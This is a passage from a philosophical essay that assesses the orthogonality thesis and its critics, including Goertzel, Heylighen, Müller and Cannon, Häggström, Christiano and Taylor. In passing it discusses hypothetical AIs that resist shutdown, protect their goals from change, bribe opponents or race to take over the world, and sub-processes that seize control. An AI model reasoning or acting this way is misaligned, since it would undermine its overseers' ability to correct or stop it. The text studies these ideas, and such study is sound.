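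2. No mind can form new problems in this sense without revising its final goals.
3. So every generally intelligent mind revises its final goals as it develops.
4. A true paperclip maximiser never revises its final goal.
5. So no true paperclip maximiser is generally intelligent.

The conclusion follows from the premises only because of the words "every" and "no". If "most" replaced "every", the paperclip maximiser could be an exception. Weinbaum and Veitas give examples of open-ended processes in evolution, brains and societies, but these don't show that every possible mind must be open-ended. Their theory even allows for agents with almost fixed identities.

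The claim that new problems require new final goals also needs more support. A mathematician may spend fifty years inventing new problems, all in service of the same final goal of understanding prime numbers. Critics could defend the claim by defining "general intelligence" to include goal revision, or by arguing that general minds can do something that a mind with a fixed goal cannot.

### Ruling out the paperclip maximiser by definition

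In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel starts from a definition of open-ended intelligence, which is, very roughly, the ability to keep going as an individual and to become something beyond what one currently is, with limited resources and in unpredictable situations. He argues that no such mind would cover the universe with paperclips, because it would destroy itself in the process. He accepts that a paperclip maximiser may be possible, but he would class it as "a rogue physical process analogous to an atom bomb" rather than a general intelligence.

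However, an atom bomb can't buy steel, predict what its enemies will do or persuade a security guard to let it in, whereas a paperclip maximiser might do all of these things better than any human. Calling the maximiser a rogue physical process wouldn't make it less capable, and it would still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense. So the definition makes the argument's conclusion true without contradicting the orthogonality thesis.

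*Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, uses "wisdom" rather than "intelligence" for asking whether a goal is worth pursuing: "Wisdom governs optimization; intelligence performs it." By this definition, the paperclip maximiser is brilliant but unwise, whereas by Goertzel's it isn't generally intelligent at all. Both descriptions could fit the same machine, and the reasons to avoid it would be the same.

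Weinbaum and Veitas present their concept more modestly than Goertzel does. They call open-ended intelligence "complementary" to the goal-based kind and say that the conventional view explains well how agents with stable values adapt. Their definition may well suit researchers who study how minds form, even if it can't show what a mind with a fixed goal couldn't do.

A critic might reply that Bostrom's thesis is also true by definition. If intelligence is skill at achieving whatever goals one has, it seems trivially compatible with any goal. This is partly fair, but the thesis could still be false on Bostrom's own definition. Perhaps no mind can become very good at planning unless its goals change along the way. Critics who could establish this as a fact about minds would refute the thesis.

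### What would a fixed goal prevent?

To show that goals and intelligence cannot be separated, critics need to identify a task that requires intelligence in Bostrom's sense and that every agent with a fixed final goal would fail. In the most developed recent proposal, Heylighen argues that such an agent could not work out what to pay attention to.

His argument rests on the *frame problem*, the difficulty of deciding which of countless facts and possibilities matter in a given situation. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30^60 possible sequences, or roughly 4 × 10^88, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible sequences. The real world has no fixed set of moves or words, so an agent that tried to check every possibility would never act.

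According to Heylighen, organisms cope because their values direct them to what is relevant. An animal spits out a bitter berry without calculating the effects of the poison. Taste, fear, curiosity and many other built-in preferences guide its attention, and they limit each other when they conflict. He therefore thinks that prediction and valuation are inseparable, which is close to the AI researcher Jessica Taylor's claim that values and beliefs cannot be separated.

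Heylighen argues that an AI that cared only about paperclips would lose this guidance. It would have to list every obstacle to making them, including hurricanes, termites, sunspots and burrowing rodents, and then find the best way to deal with each. The solutions would interfere with one another: if the AI replaced wooden parts with metal ones to avoid termite damage, it would then have to deal with rust. He concludes that no physically possible computer could finish these calculations.

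This is a good argument against any agent that insists on checking everything, even one that changes its goals every week. But intelligence in Bostrom's sense doesn't require perfect plans. Müller and Cannon (2021) point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that programs such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero already play board games at a superhuman level. Their single fixed goal is to win. Training has taught them which moves deserve attention, so they don't examine 10^88 sequences.

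Heylighen could fairly answer that a board game is a closed world with clear rules. He agrees that more computing power helps with chess and theorem-proving, but doubts that it helps as much with societies or the weather. So game-playing programs don't prove that an agent with a fixed goal could manage in the open world, though they show that a learned sense of relevance can serve a single goal. Heylighen would have to explain why an agent outside games must value the relevant things for their own sake. For example, a paperclip-maker could learn to notice smoke immediately only because fires destroy factories.

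Heylighen also predicts that a language model forced to maximise one quantity would become less flexible and creative, and therefore worse even at maximising that quantity. This claim is more promising because somebody could test it. He supports it with reasoning about how such models work, and his case against the single-minded maximiser is a calculation rather than an experiment.

Weinbaum and Veitas suggest another possible failure. They write that once an agent has achieved or maximised what it values, it has exhausted its potential for further exploration. This might be true of someone whose only wish was to climb Everest. It seems less of a problem for an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi, since it will never run out of digits and could always look for faster methods.

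Goertzel's complaint about Yudkowsky's ideal AI points to a different inability. An agent with a fixed goal could learn that it had misunderstood the world and change its plans completely, but it would not stop wanting what it had wanted before. If that is the task it fails, the critics have only restated that its goal is fixed.

### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology when they wrote the paper, approach the issue from a different direction. They examine a standard argument that AI poses an *existential risk*, which here means a risk of human extinction. They reconstruct it like this:

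1. There is a realistic chance that superintelligent AI will arrive, and humans would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises of the argument are true, but that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. People who predict superintelligent AI have in mind something like human intelligence, only much greater. Müller and Cannon call this *general intelligence*, and they think it includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. People who defend the orthogonality thesis mean *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good ways of reaching a fixed goal. If Müller and Cannon are right, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

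Müller and Cannon consider whether using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout would repair the argument. If the word always means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis has to hold for minds that can think about their goals, as humans do. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this way of life and give it up. Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a superintelligent mind might fail to do the same: it might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but never do so, reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the revision. They find all four implausible, because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

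But this only shows that a reflective mind *can* change its goals. A nun might seriously reconsider her vows every year and renew them every time, and her reflection would still be real. To refute the possibility thesis, Müller and Cannon would need to show that no sufficiently intelligent mind could seriously reconsider its goal of making paperclips and keep it every time.

If "intelligence" always means instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon ask, how could an AI become dangerous? A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to realise that it can't win if somebody switches it off, and perhaps that it could win by bribing its opponent. They imagine a much-improved version of AlphaGo that has these thoughts. Defenders of the standard argument assume that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things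 are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They argue that a mind able to reason about being switched off should also be able to question whether winning at Go matters most.

They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. The example describes flexible thinking very well, but it doesn't help their case much, because the general changes her view of nearly everything except whether to win the war. This suggests that an agent can constantly redefine its problems while its final goal stays the same. It also suggests that the line between the two kinds of thought need not be arbitrary, since the agent has a reason to think about whatever affects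 its goal.

Müller and Cannon also consider two assumptions that might rescue the standard argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so an AI could not discover a better one by reflecting. The other is that an AI might see what it ought to do but have no motivation to do it. They reply that defenders of the argument have not stated or justified the first assumption, and that the second would need a substantial defence.

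They reject the combined argument for existential risk, but they accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, the sense of intelligence Bostrom used in defining the thesis. They warn that highly capable instrumental AI could still cause significant damage.

### Replies to Müller and Cannon

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any mental ability that would not serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental. A superintelligent AI might sometimes reflect on its final goal, but it would need a standard for judging the alternatives, and its only standard would come from its present goal. An AI that wanted paperclips and wondered whether to protect ecosystems instead would ask which choice would lead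 to more paperclips, and it would usually decide to keep its goal.

Häggström also answers the charge that the line between thoughts is arbitrary. An AI can consider a claim without coming to believe it, and greater intelligence makes some claims harder to believe, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Müller and Cannon's AI could consider whether killing everyone would have "negative utility". If utility means games of Go won, and the killing would not change the number of wins, then the claim is false and a very intelligent AI would reject it. Häggström adds that people may change their goals so readily because they are confused about what they want. This is speculative, but it could explain human development, and Goertzel doesn't rule it out.

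In one of Häggström's examples, an AI revises its final goal. A more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and can read its code. It promises to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser switches to protecting ecosystems, and to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser works out that switching will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström co-wrote, explains that such cases are counterexamples to the claim that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal can exist in *every* environment. They leave open whether each pairing can exist in *some* environment, since the maximiser would have kept its goal if it had not been captured.

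The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip-making AI couldn't simply see that ecosystems were worthier than paperclips. Häggström answered that an AI that switched for this reason must have wanted all along to make paperclips only until it found something better. He now admits that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

Häggström also allows that his reasoning would mostly fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them would make it act on them. Together, these claims would support the view that goals and intelligence cannot be separated more directly than anything in Weinbaum and Veitas, since they would apply to every sufficiently intelligent mind. Häggström doubts that all three are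 true but does not rule it out.

At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström compares these positions by picturing an AI's goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, the point could stop almost anywhere. If the three moral claims are true, it could stop in only one place. Häggström mentions in passing that it might never stop, as would be the case for a mind that was open-ended in Goertzel's sense. But this would count against the possibility thesis only if no superintelligent mind could have a goal that stopped moving.

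More recent work has tried to avoid the ambiguity in the word "intelligence". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes its dangerous AI as having "superhuman capabilities" and explains intelligence as being very good at means-ends reasoning. An argument in these terms doesn't require the AI to reflect on its goals as people do. Müller and Cannon could still ask whether means-ends reasoning would be enough to produce those capabilities, but that question is about what such a system could do, not about what "intelligence" means.

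Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, considers the view that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other, so that a superintelligence would have good goals. He grants that, other things being equal, we should expect more intelligent people to be better at moral reasoning, and cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. But he argues that the view misconstrues the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, and it does seem to conflate being good at moral reasoning with wanting to do what is right. Aaronson's observation also has exceptions (Dung names the physicist Werner Heisenberg), and the possibility thesis requires only that there be exceptions.

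### What the existence proofs assume

The critics have a fair complaint about the evidence that goals and intelligence can be separated. As Christiano noted, agents with unlimited computing power establish nothing about efficient ones, and Heylighen's argument suggests why the difference might matter. AIXI never has to decide what to ignore, but real minds always do, and Heylighen thinks they need a rich set of values to do so. AIXI also counts as intelligent only because it gets high rewards, a standard that Weinbaum and Veitas reject.

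Armstrong's oracle argument is harder to dismiss in this way, because it doesn't require unlimited computing power. It does require an oracle that already knows how to divide up the world and which facts bear on a question. A critic could say that such an oracle would have to come from a long process in which its values changed many times. Even so, someone could wait until the process had produced a good oracle and then connect it to a simple device whose goal was to make paperclips. To rule this out, the critic would have to show that the oracle's skill would fade once its values stopped changing, or that the oracle could not use its skill for a goal it did not share.

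Researchers could look for such an effect by letting two copies of a system develop freely, then fixing the final goals of one copy and giving both unfamiliar problems. If the copy with fixed goals gradually fell behind at planning and prediction, the critics would have the kind of evidence their argument now lacks. They would still need a reason to think the same would happen to every possible design.

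## The case that only the strong form fails

If keeping a mind's goals fixed gradually made it worse at planning, a brilliant paperclip-maker could still exist, but minds whose goals can change would become brilliant more easily. Several writers hold a position like this. They accept that minds with odd goals are possible, but argue that gaining intelligence changes what a mind wants, so intelligence and goals are correlated. If they are right, the possibility thesis holds but strong orthogonality fails.

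### What strong orthogonality requires

Yudkowsky's argument for strong orthogonality relies on a thought experiment in which aliens pay people for paperclips. To earn the money, people would only have to predict how many paperclips each plan would produce and search for one that would produce many. Arbital points out that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same two factual questions.

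Some goals are hard no matter who pursues them. One of Yudkowsky's examples is making a scrambled code, computed from the quantum state of the whole universe, equal zero as often as possible. Nobody would know how to do this, however much they were paid. Strong orthogonality allows for this kind of difficulty because it comes from the goal, but rules out any further difficulty that comes from wanting the goal for its own sake.

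This makes the claim falsifiable. Suppose minds had special trouble working out how to make sure they kept pursuing a goal, unless that goal was kindness to all. Yudkowsky accepts that this would count against him, and he refuses to save the thesis by treating the trouble as part of the goal's difficulty. Critics who appeal to goal revision think that minds do have trouble keeping their goals, so they can use his test.

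Yudkowsky argues that a very intelligent paperclip-maker would study physics even without curiosity. In his view, anyone who objects that it would neglect electromagnetism and fall behind a mind that loved physics has just thought of a better plan for making paperclips, and the paperclip-maker would have thought of it too. This reply works for any subject that an onlooker can name, but less well for the constant small choices about what to think about next, because deciding whether a question deserves attention also takes time. The entry concedes that an efficient agent needs some way of ranking experiments and questions, and Heylighen would say that a rich set of values helps provide one.

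### How efficient the paperclip-maker has to be

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much inefficiency would refute the thesis. Readers of the Arbital entry could record how likely they thought the thesis was to be true, and their confidence surprised Christiano (2015). He asked whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent could be a stupid search procedure with enormous computing power, or whether it had to use its power efficiently. He thought the second reading made more sense, and on that reading he called 99 per cent confidence "clearly crazy".

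Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95 per cent as efficient in its thinking as any other agent with the same resources, and about equal in technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter test, in which the maximiser's efficiency had to approach 100 per cent as it became more sophisticated. A permanent handicap of 5 per cent would therefore meet Yudkowsky's test but not Christiano's. If the thesis required only 50 per cent efficiency, Christiano would call it very likely, but he still thought 99 per cent confidence was far too high.

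The stricter test fits the wording of strong orthogonality better, since "at least that good" rules out any handicap. But under that test, even a slight unavoidable handicap from wanting paperclips would refute the claim.

In a comment on Arbital, Christiano suggested why some goals might be harder to pursue than others. A powerful mind may contain many internal processes, and some may become better at multiplying themselves than at serving the mind's goal. Keeping them in check would take constant effort, and a mind that only wanted to spread might save some of that effort by letting them run. Some useful algorithms might also work by optimising what a system senses, so that directing them at the outside world uses up a fixed fraction of the system's resources.

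His remaining suggestion is that if a mind devotes a billionth of its storage and internal communication to its goal, it cannot take the goal into account in most of its small decisions. A more complicated goal would need more room. The mind could shorten it to something like "I want whatever is written in the envelope over there", but even that might be longer than the simplest possible goal.

Christiano presents these as guesses. He suspects that the first two may be the same idea, and he cares more about the general point that nobody understands these systems well.

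Yudkowsky asked how much a 5 per cent handicap would matter to an AI with human values. Christiano imagined two projects racing to take over the world, whose productivity typically varies by a factor of two through luck. The handicapped project would still win about 48 per cent of the time. He called this "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic", but noted that the disadvantage would grow over a longer contest or with more competitors. He worried more that people make sloppy estimates, and that an approach they believe is 10 per cent as effective as another may really be 0.0001 per cent as effective.

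### The Obliqueness Thesis

Jessica Taylor expects much more than a small handicap. She used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the successor to the Singularity Institute. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), she rejects both strong orthogonality and what she calls the Diagonality Thesis, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. "Diagonality" comes from the philosopher Nick Land, who wrote of a "diagonal" between intelligence and goals. "Obliqueness" refers to a line that is neither at right angles to another line nor parallel to it. Taylor thinks greater intelligence changes a mind's values in somewhat predictable ways, but different minds can still end up wanting different things.

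She mainly argues against the idea that a mind divides neatly into values, which thinking leaves unchanged, and beliefs, which thinking brings closer to the truth. She offers several informal arguments and admits that none is rigorous.

One argument starts from *bounded rationality*, the rationality available to an agent with limited time and computing power. An ideal agent has perfectly consistent preferences and adjusts its beliefs perfectly to the evidence, but in a complicated world this takes more computation than any real agent can do. Unintelligent agents therefore tend to have inconsistent preferences. Intelligent agents have a reason to make theirs consistent, since an agent with circular preferences can lose all its money. So preferences should become more consistent as intelligence increases.

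This correlation is real, but it mostly concerns the form of an agent's goals rather than their content. A mind can, with perfect consistency, want as many paperclips as possible, or as many staples. The possibility thesis therefore fails only for inconsistent preferences, which its defenders already exclude. If strong orthogonality covers those preferences too, the correlation is a problem for it, but not because of goals like maximizing paperclips.

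Taylor also argues that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain and would pay £6 to avoid getting wet. Bob thinks the chance is 25 per cent but would pay £12. Leaving the umbrella at home costs each of them £3 on average. If both find carrying it a £2 nuisance, both will take it, and nobody could tell from this choice which of them fears rain more and which merely expects it more. In general, an agent picks the action *a* that maximises

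Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

where P(w) is the probability of each possible world w, and U(a, w) is the value of taking action *a* in that world. If you double one world's P and halve its U, the total stays the same.

Taylor doubts that values are independent of intelligence, since nobody thinks that beliefs are. She sees Yudkowsky's argument about the aliens as replacing a strange desire for paperclips with a strange belief about who will pay for them. More intelligent people would revise that belief, for instance by asking which aliens were honest and what they would accept as a paperclip.

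She considers this argument weaker than the one from bounded rationality, and it seems to count against neither thesis. It shows that an observer watching Ann may be unable to separate her beliefs from her values. But a programmer who writes an agent's probabilities in one file and its goal in another can still tell them apart, and can improve the probabilities without changing the goal.

### Logical induction

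Taylor thinks limited reasoners are better modeled by *logical induction*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a betting market. A share in "the 10^50th digit of pi is 7" pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the share's price is the probability the algorithm assigns to the statement, so it might start at about ten cents. The traders are computer programs that look for patterns in different ways, and a theorem prover gradually settles their bets. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but over time its prices become consistent with one another and hard for any trader to exploit.

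Gödel showed that some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and the market's prices for them can end up almost anywhere. This counts against diagonality, since two such reasoners could think forever and still disagree. But these prices also move as traders notice how the statements bear on others, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which statements these are. Taylor therefore cannot separate the opinions that reflection changes from those it leaves alone. If somebody added a symbol for "how good this outcome is", the market would revise its judgements about goodness too.

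Whether this would be goal revision depends on what the symbol stands for. If it stands for the number of paperclips, the market is only improving its estimate of a quantity, much as the medical student in the first section learned more about what she already wanted. If nothing fixes what it stands for, the agent's values are taking shape as it thinks. So logical induction gives an example of a reasoner that might not keep its values, but the possibility thesis is compatible with any number of such reasoners. To refute strong orthogonality, Taylor would have to show that every efficient reasoner must store its values in symbols whose meaning isn't fixed.

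Her evidence that values and beliefs can't be kept apart is that attempts to separate them have failed. MIRI researchers tried for some time to recast logical induction as ordinary updating on evidence, without success. In other theoretical designs, an internal process acquires its own aims and takes over. For example, a trader might manipulate the prices to get itself run in the real world. These processes resemble the self-multiplying ones that worried Christiano. A commenter replied that a capable agent could build an immune system against them. Neither she nor the commenter can point to a working example, and failed designs are weak evidence that no design would succeed.

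### What a goal refers to after a change of physics

Intelligence can alter goals more directly through a change of *ontology*, the set of things and categories an agent uses to describe the world and state its goals. If the agent learns that those things do not exist, or only roughly match what does, it may no longer know what it wants.

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear in its description of the world. It has to translate its goal before it can plan.

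De Blanc tested a method for translating goals on a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program searches for a map φ from states in the new model to states in the old one, such that each model predicts the other's behaviour as closely as possible. The agent then values each new state s as much as the old state it corresponds to, so if the old goal is U, the new goal is U(φ(s)). The program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old middle squares. The agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, as common sense would suggest. But de Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take far too much computation for a large model of the world.

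A goal about paperclips is harder to translate than one about corridors. Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible, and its first ontology treats "paperclip" as a basic kind of object, like a chess piece. Every paperclip it has met was a bent steel wire, a few centimetres long, that could hold sheets of paper together. It then learns from better physics that these objects are arrangements of iron atoms that spring back when pushed apart. Now it can imagine a loop with the same shape but only a few hundred atoms long, too small to hold any paper. It can also imagine a plate that holds paper by static electricity, which Geraschenko had in mind when he asked whether a maximiser might "take liberties" after learning about electrostatics. If shape is what matters, the agent should make the tiny loops, because it can get far more of them from the same steel. If holding paper is what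 matters, the loops are worthless. The agent's old goal doesn't settle which matters, because shape and function had always gone together.

The goal of keeping the *same person* alive raises a similar problem. Suppose an agent takes this to mean preserving the very atoms in someone's body. A machine that destroyed the body and rebuilt it elsewhere from other atoms would then kill the person. But in quantum physics, two atoms of the same kind in the same state have no separate identities, so the agent can no longer base survival on keeping these very atoms rather than others exactly like them. It could decide that the pattern matters, so the person survives the machine, or that an unbroken physical process matters, so the person dies. Both readings agree with the old goal about everyone who has never used such a machine.

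Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes such choices as value-laden. An agent that wanted diamonds and thought carbon was basic would have to decide, after discovering neutrons, whether the heavier carbon-14 counted. People face the same difficulty in deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the parts of a human mind. Learning more about brains doesn't settle that question.

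The entry also describes an agent that refuses to change its ontology, because its designers let it consider only universes made from classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it concludes that a gigantic computer, itself built from classical atoms, is feeding it a simulation. It then tries to make diamonds in the world outside. Its goal is stable, but it would probably be bad at making diamonds in our universe. An agent can evidently be devoted to something that doesn't exist, and Yudkowsky cited this case when Geraschenko asked whether an AI could maximise phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed fire released. He thought the answer should be the same for phlogiston as for paperclips.

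Changes of ontology therefore barely affect the possibility thesis. At most, they threaten goals that make no sense in any accurate picture of the world. They are a more serious problem for strong orthogonality, because rebuilding a goal after each discovery is an example of the difficulty that Yudkowsky agreed would count against it. If the concept of a paperclip is harder to rebuild than the concept of temperature, an agent that wants paperclips has extra work to do.

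### Whether a goal can survive translation

The obvious reply is that a sensible agent would carry its goal over to its new understanding of the world. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value heat for its own sake and then learn that it is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because the universe contains no real heat, or they could conclude that heat does exist and go on valuing it as particle motion. The entry recommends the second response as a default.

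But it presents this as advice, not a prediction. It accepts that someone who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as someone who came to value moving particles, so wanting to be consistent gives no reason to choose one over the other. The translation can also be messy. People who had valued both the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire would find they had been valuing two different things.

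Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had written about ontological crises in humans, raised the further possibility in the comments on Taylor's post that somebody might discover a general procedure for moving an agent's values from any ontology to any other. Taylor had said she had looked at the problem for a while and doubted it had a satisfactory solution. Dai was right to think this was very weak evidence that it had none.

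Taylor expects translation to remain difficult because physics has not developed simply by adding detail to old theories while keeping their structure. If it had, translation would be easy. She compares the problem to having the wrong idea of how the rooms in a house connect, and being able to line up the old plan with the real one only by warping it. You could choose the translation with the least warping, but there are many ways to measure warping, and picking one seems to her more like a preference than a requirement of reason. If so, two equally intelligent agents could start with the same goal, learn the same physics and end up wanting different things.

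A recent theorem suggests that this depends on the goal. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about some part of the world. They prove that one agent can be sure its concept will translate into the other's terms if and only if the concept meets two conditions. First, once you know the concept's value, the separate parts of the system give no further information about one another. Second, each part is enough by itself to reveal the value. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. Every large chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and once you know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about the state of another.

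Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss orthogonality, but their result gives some reason to think that de Blanc's agent, which wanted to control a temperature, could keep its goal. It is less clear that "paperclip" would meet the theorem's conditions once the agent has to consider tiny loops and charged plates. The theorem therefore weakens the claim that learning must distort every goal, but it also gives a reason to think that some goals survive learning better than others. If the fragile goals take extra work to keep, that difference contradicts strong orthogonality.

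### Symmetries noticed on reflection

Taylor's argument from symmetry concerns changes of mind that need no new physics. People who think hard about ethics and decision-making often become more willing to accept odd conclusions. They may decide that most people are much too cautious about bets, because their caution implies that extra money loses its value implausibly fast, or that a perfect computer copy of a person would matter as much as the person. In each case, they can't find a defensible difference between two things they had treated differently. Taylor thinks it is hard to describe this as learning new facts while one's values stay the same.

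Taylor's argument suggests that Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays would eventually ask what was special about Tuesdays and, finding nothing, start to care about all his pain. Many people probably would. But he would need to want his concerns to be free of arbitrary exceptions, and intelligence in Bostrom's sense does not include that wish. A planner could notice that Tuesdays are no different from other days and remain indifferent to pain on them. The people in Taylor's examples are also an unrepresentative sample, because people who enjoy tidy principles are more likely to spend years thinking about them.

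So this argument supports a likelihood claim about minds that resemble ours. It would count against strong orthogonality if ignoring a symmetry in its values made an agent worse at noticing symmetries in general, and against the possibility thesis only if someone proved the kind of theorem Geraschenko hopes for. Neither result would be a problem for an agent that valued every paperclip equally, because its goal is about as symmetrical as a goal can be.

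### When goals and abilities develop together

A 2026 argument based on selection supports a similar conclusion. It relies on a distinction between the goal an observer might attribute to a creature, such as spreading its genes, and the goals the creature represents to itself. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid heat but can't want a job, because it has no concept of one. Even a superintelligence is smaller than the world it lives in, so some concepts will be too large for it. Selection also shapes a creature's concepts and goals together, since both persist only if they help it survive and spread. AI training also selects among systems, so we might expect an AI's goals and concepts to fit each other in the same way.

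This argument does not refute the possibility thesis, because Bostrom already excluded goals too complicated for the agent, and a superintelligence can grasp the concept of a paperclip. Taylor similarly says that animals unable to do mathematics will not value its beauty, but a commenter replied that this concerns whether an agent can understand a goal, not how well it can pursue one. The argument is stronger as a claim about likelihood, because it gives a reason to study which goals a given kind of training tends to produce.

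*Orthogonality is expensive* examines the extra computation needed to keep goals separate from abilities. A system with a world model, a planner and a separate goal can take on a new goal without relearning everything, but it has to search for a plan each time it acts. Many trained systems instead learn directly which actions bring reward. They do most of their computation during training, exploit patterns that recur in the task and never learn features of the world that don't affect the reward. They therefore act quickly and with little computation, but they may be nearly useless if the reward changes.

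This is a good reason not to picture a real AI as an engine with interchangeable goals. But strong orthogonality compares agents that have different goals from the start, so this is not yet an argument against it. A courier who learned the paperclip round could be as quick as one who learned the staple round.

### How large the correlation might be

How much obliqueness matters in practice depends on the angle between intelligence and values. Taylor guesses that it is about 3 degrees, where 0 would mean full convergence and 90 would mean orthogonality, though she says it is hard even to formulate the question this number answers. A commenter suggested 60 degrees.

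In statistics, the cosine of the angle between two variables is their correlation, so 3 degrees would mean a correlation of 0.999 and 60 degrees would mean 0.5. But goals aren't numbers, so to calculate a correlation, someone would need to define how far apart paperclips and human happiness are, and choose which population of minds to sample. Nobody has done this, so the two figures are closer to impressions than to estimates.

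The commenter who proposed 60 degrees thought that the weak thesis survives all of Taylor's arguments. For any consistent goal that fits an accurate picture of the world, some path of learning should lead to an arbitrarily intelligent agent with that goal. The commenter also thought that no one is yet close to being able to say how often real methods of building agents would produce such an agent. Taylor seems to mostly agree about what is possible. When pressed on why she rejects full convergence, she answered that things like paperclip maximisers seem possible and coherent.

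Dai asked what difference obliqueness would make in practice. If mature superintelligences can still end up with different values, and humans would endorse only some of those values, then influencing which ones they have seems as important as ever. Taylor replied that people would have less influence than they hope, and that they could not use it to bring about anything resembling their present values. She believes that no superintelligence could share existing human values exactly, and would prefer that people try to limit how far values drift with each step up in intelligence. Dai did not see how she could be confident enough to give up on the longer-term project, since that would mean ruling out several philosophical positions that nobody knows how to rule out.

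## Having a goal, keeping it and arriving at it

Taylor and Dai were arguing about what happens to a mind's values as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom's thesis is about which goals a mind could have at a given level of intelligence. Three different things might be possible here:

- *Having*: at some moment, a mind is highly intelligent and has goal G.
- *Keeping*: a mind has G, and still has it after becoming much more intelligent.
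- *Arriving*: a mind ends up highly intelligent with G, by a route that people or nature could really follow.

A photograph of a woman on a mountain top in sandals proves that someone can be on a summit in sandals. It doesn't prove that sandals would survive the climb, because she may have changed out of her boots for the photograph, or even that anyone could get there on foot, because a helicopter may have dropped her there. Similarly, an AI could arrive at wanting paperclips without having kept that goal, if it wanted something else for most of its development. And if only Armstrong's impossible designer could build a brilliant paperclip-maker, such a mind could have the goal although nobody could arrive at it.

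Goertzel's example of a growing child is evidence about whether minds keep their goals. A ten-year-old who has lost interest in toy trains has not kept a toddler's goals, but plenty of clever adults love toy trains, so the example doesn't show that intelligence prevents a mind from having such a goal.

### Where the authors stand

Each point on Bostrom's graph represents a possible agent, and the graph doesn't show how agents change over time, so his thesis is about having a goal. But one of the exceptions he allows, a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, is about keeping a goal while staying intelligent. He calls such limits on self-modifying minds "dynamical constraints" and treats them as a minor qualification, though they would be a major one if most goals turned out to be hard to keep.

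When he predicts what a superintelligence will want, he also considers whether it will keep its goals. Its designers' goal is a good guide only if the system pursues that goal stably, and a mind copied from a human brain could have its values corrupted during copying or later enhancement.

Armstrong explicitly sets aside whether an agent keeps its goal, and thinks that free variation over time would be hard even to define. But later in the same paper he discusses the AIs that humans could build, which is a question about arriving at a goal.

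Yudkowsky commits to the most, since he agrees that special difficulty in keeping a goal would count against strong orthogonality. According to the Arbital entry, so would special difficulty in working out what kind of successor would want to pursue the goal. Evidence about keeping goals could therefore refute Yudkowsky's strong claim without affecting Bostrom's. Even Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every design keeps its goals, and the entry allows that some agents' apparent goals may shift as they become more intelligent. The entry also lists "value loadability", a claim about arriving at a goal, as a refinement of the thesis. This is the claim that humans could carry out at least one method that would let them choose an advanced AI's goal freely.

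### Why an agent would protect its goal

The main argument that minds would keep their goals is what Bostrom calls *goal-content integrity*. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made a similar argument earlier, in 2008.

Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he predicts that he would commit murders if he took it, and he doesn't want anyone murdered. Häggström's paperclip maximiser usually keeps its goal for the same reason. Both need only their present goals and a good prediction, not a separate wish to stay the same. Intelligence makes such predictions better.

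Learning gives an agent grounds to revise its beliefs but usually not its final goals, although the same reasoning might seem to protect both. A man who thinks the sky is green would expect to be wrong after taking a pill that made him think it blue. But he can look up, and he has a reason to, because he will plan better if he knows the sky's colour. In ordinary circumstances, nothing a paperclip-maker could observe would lead it to expect more paperclips if it stopped wanting them.

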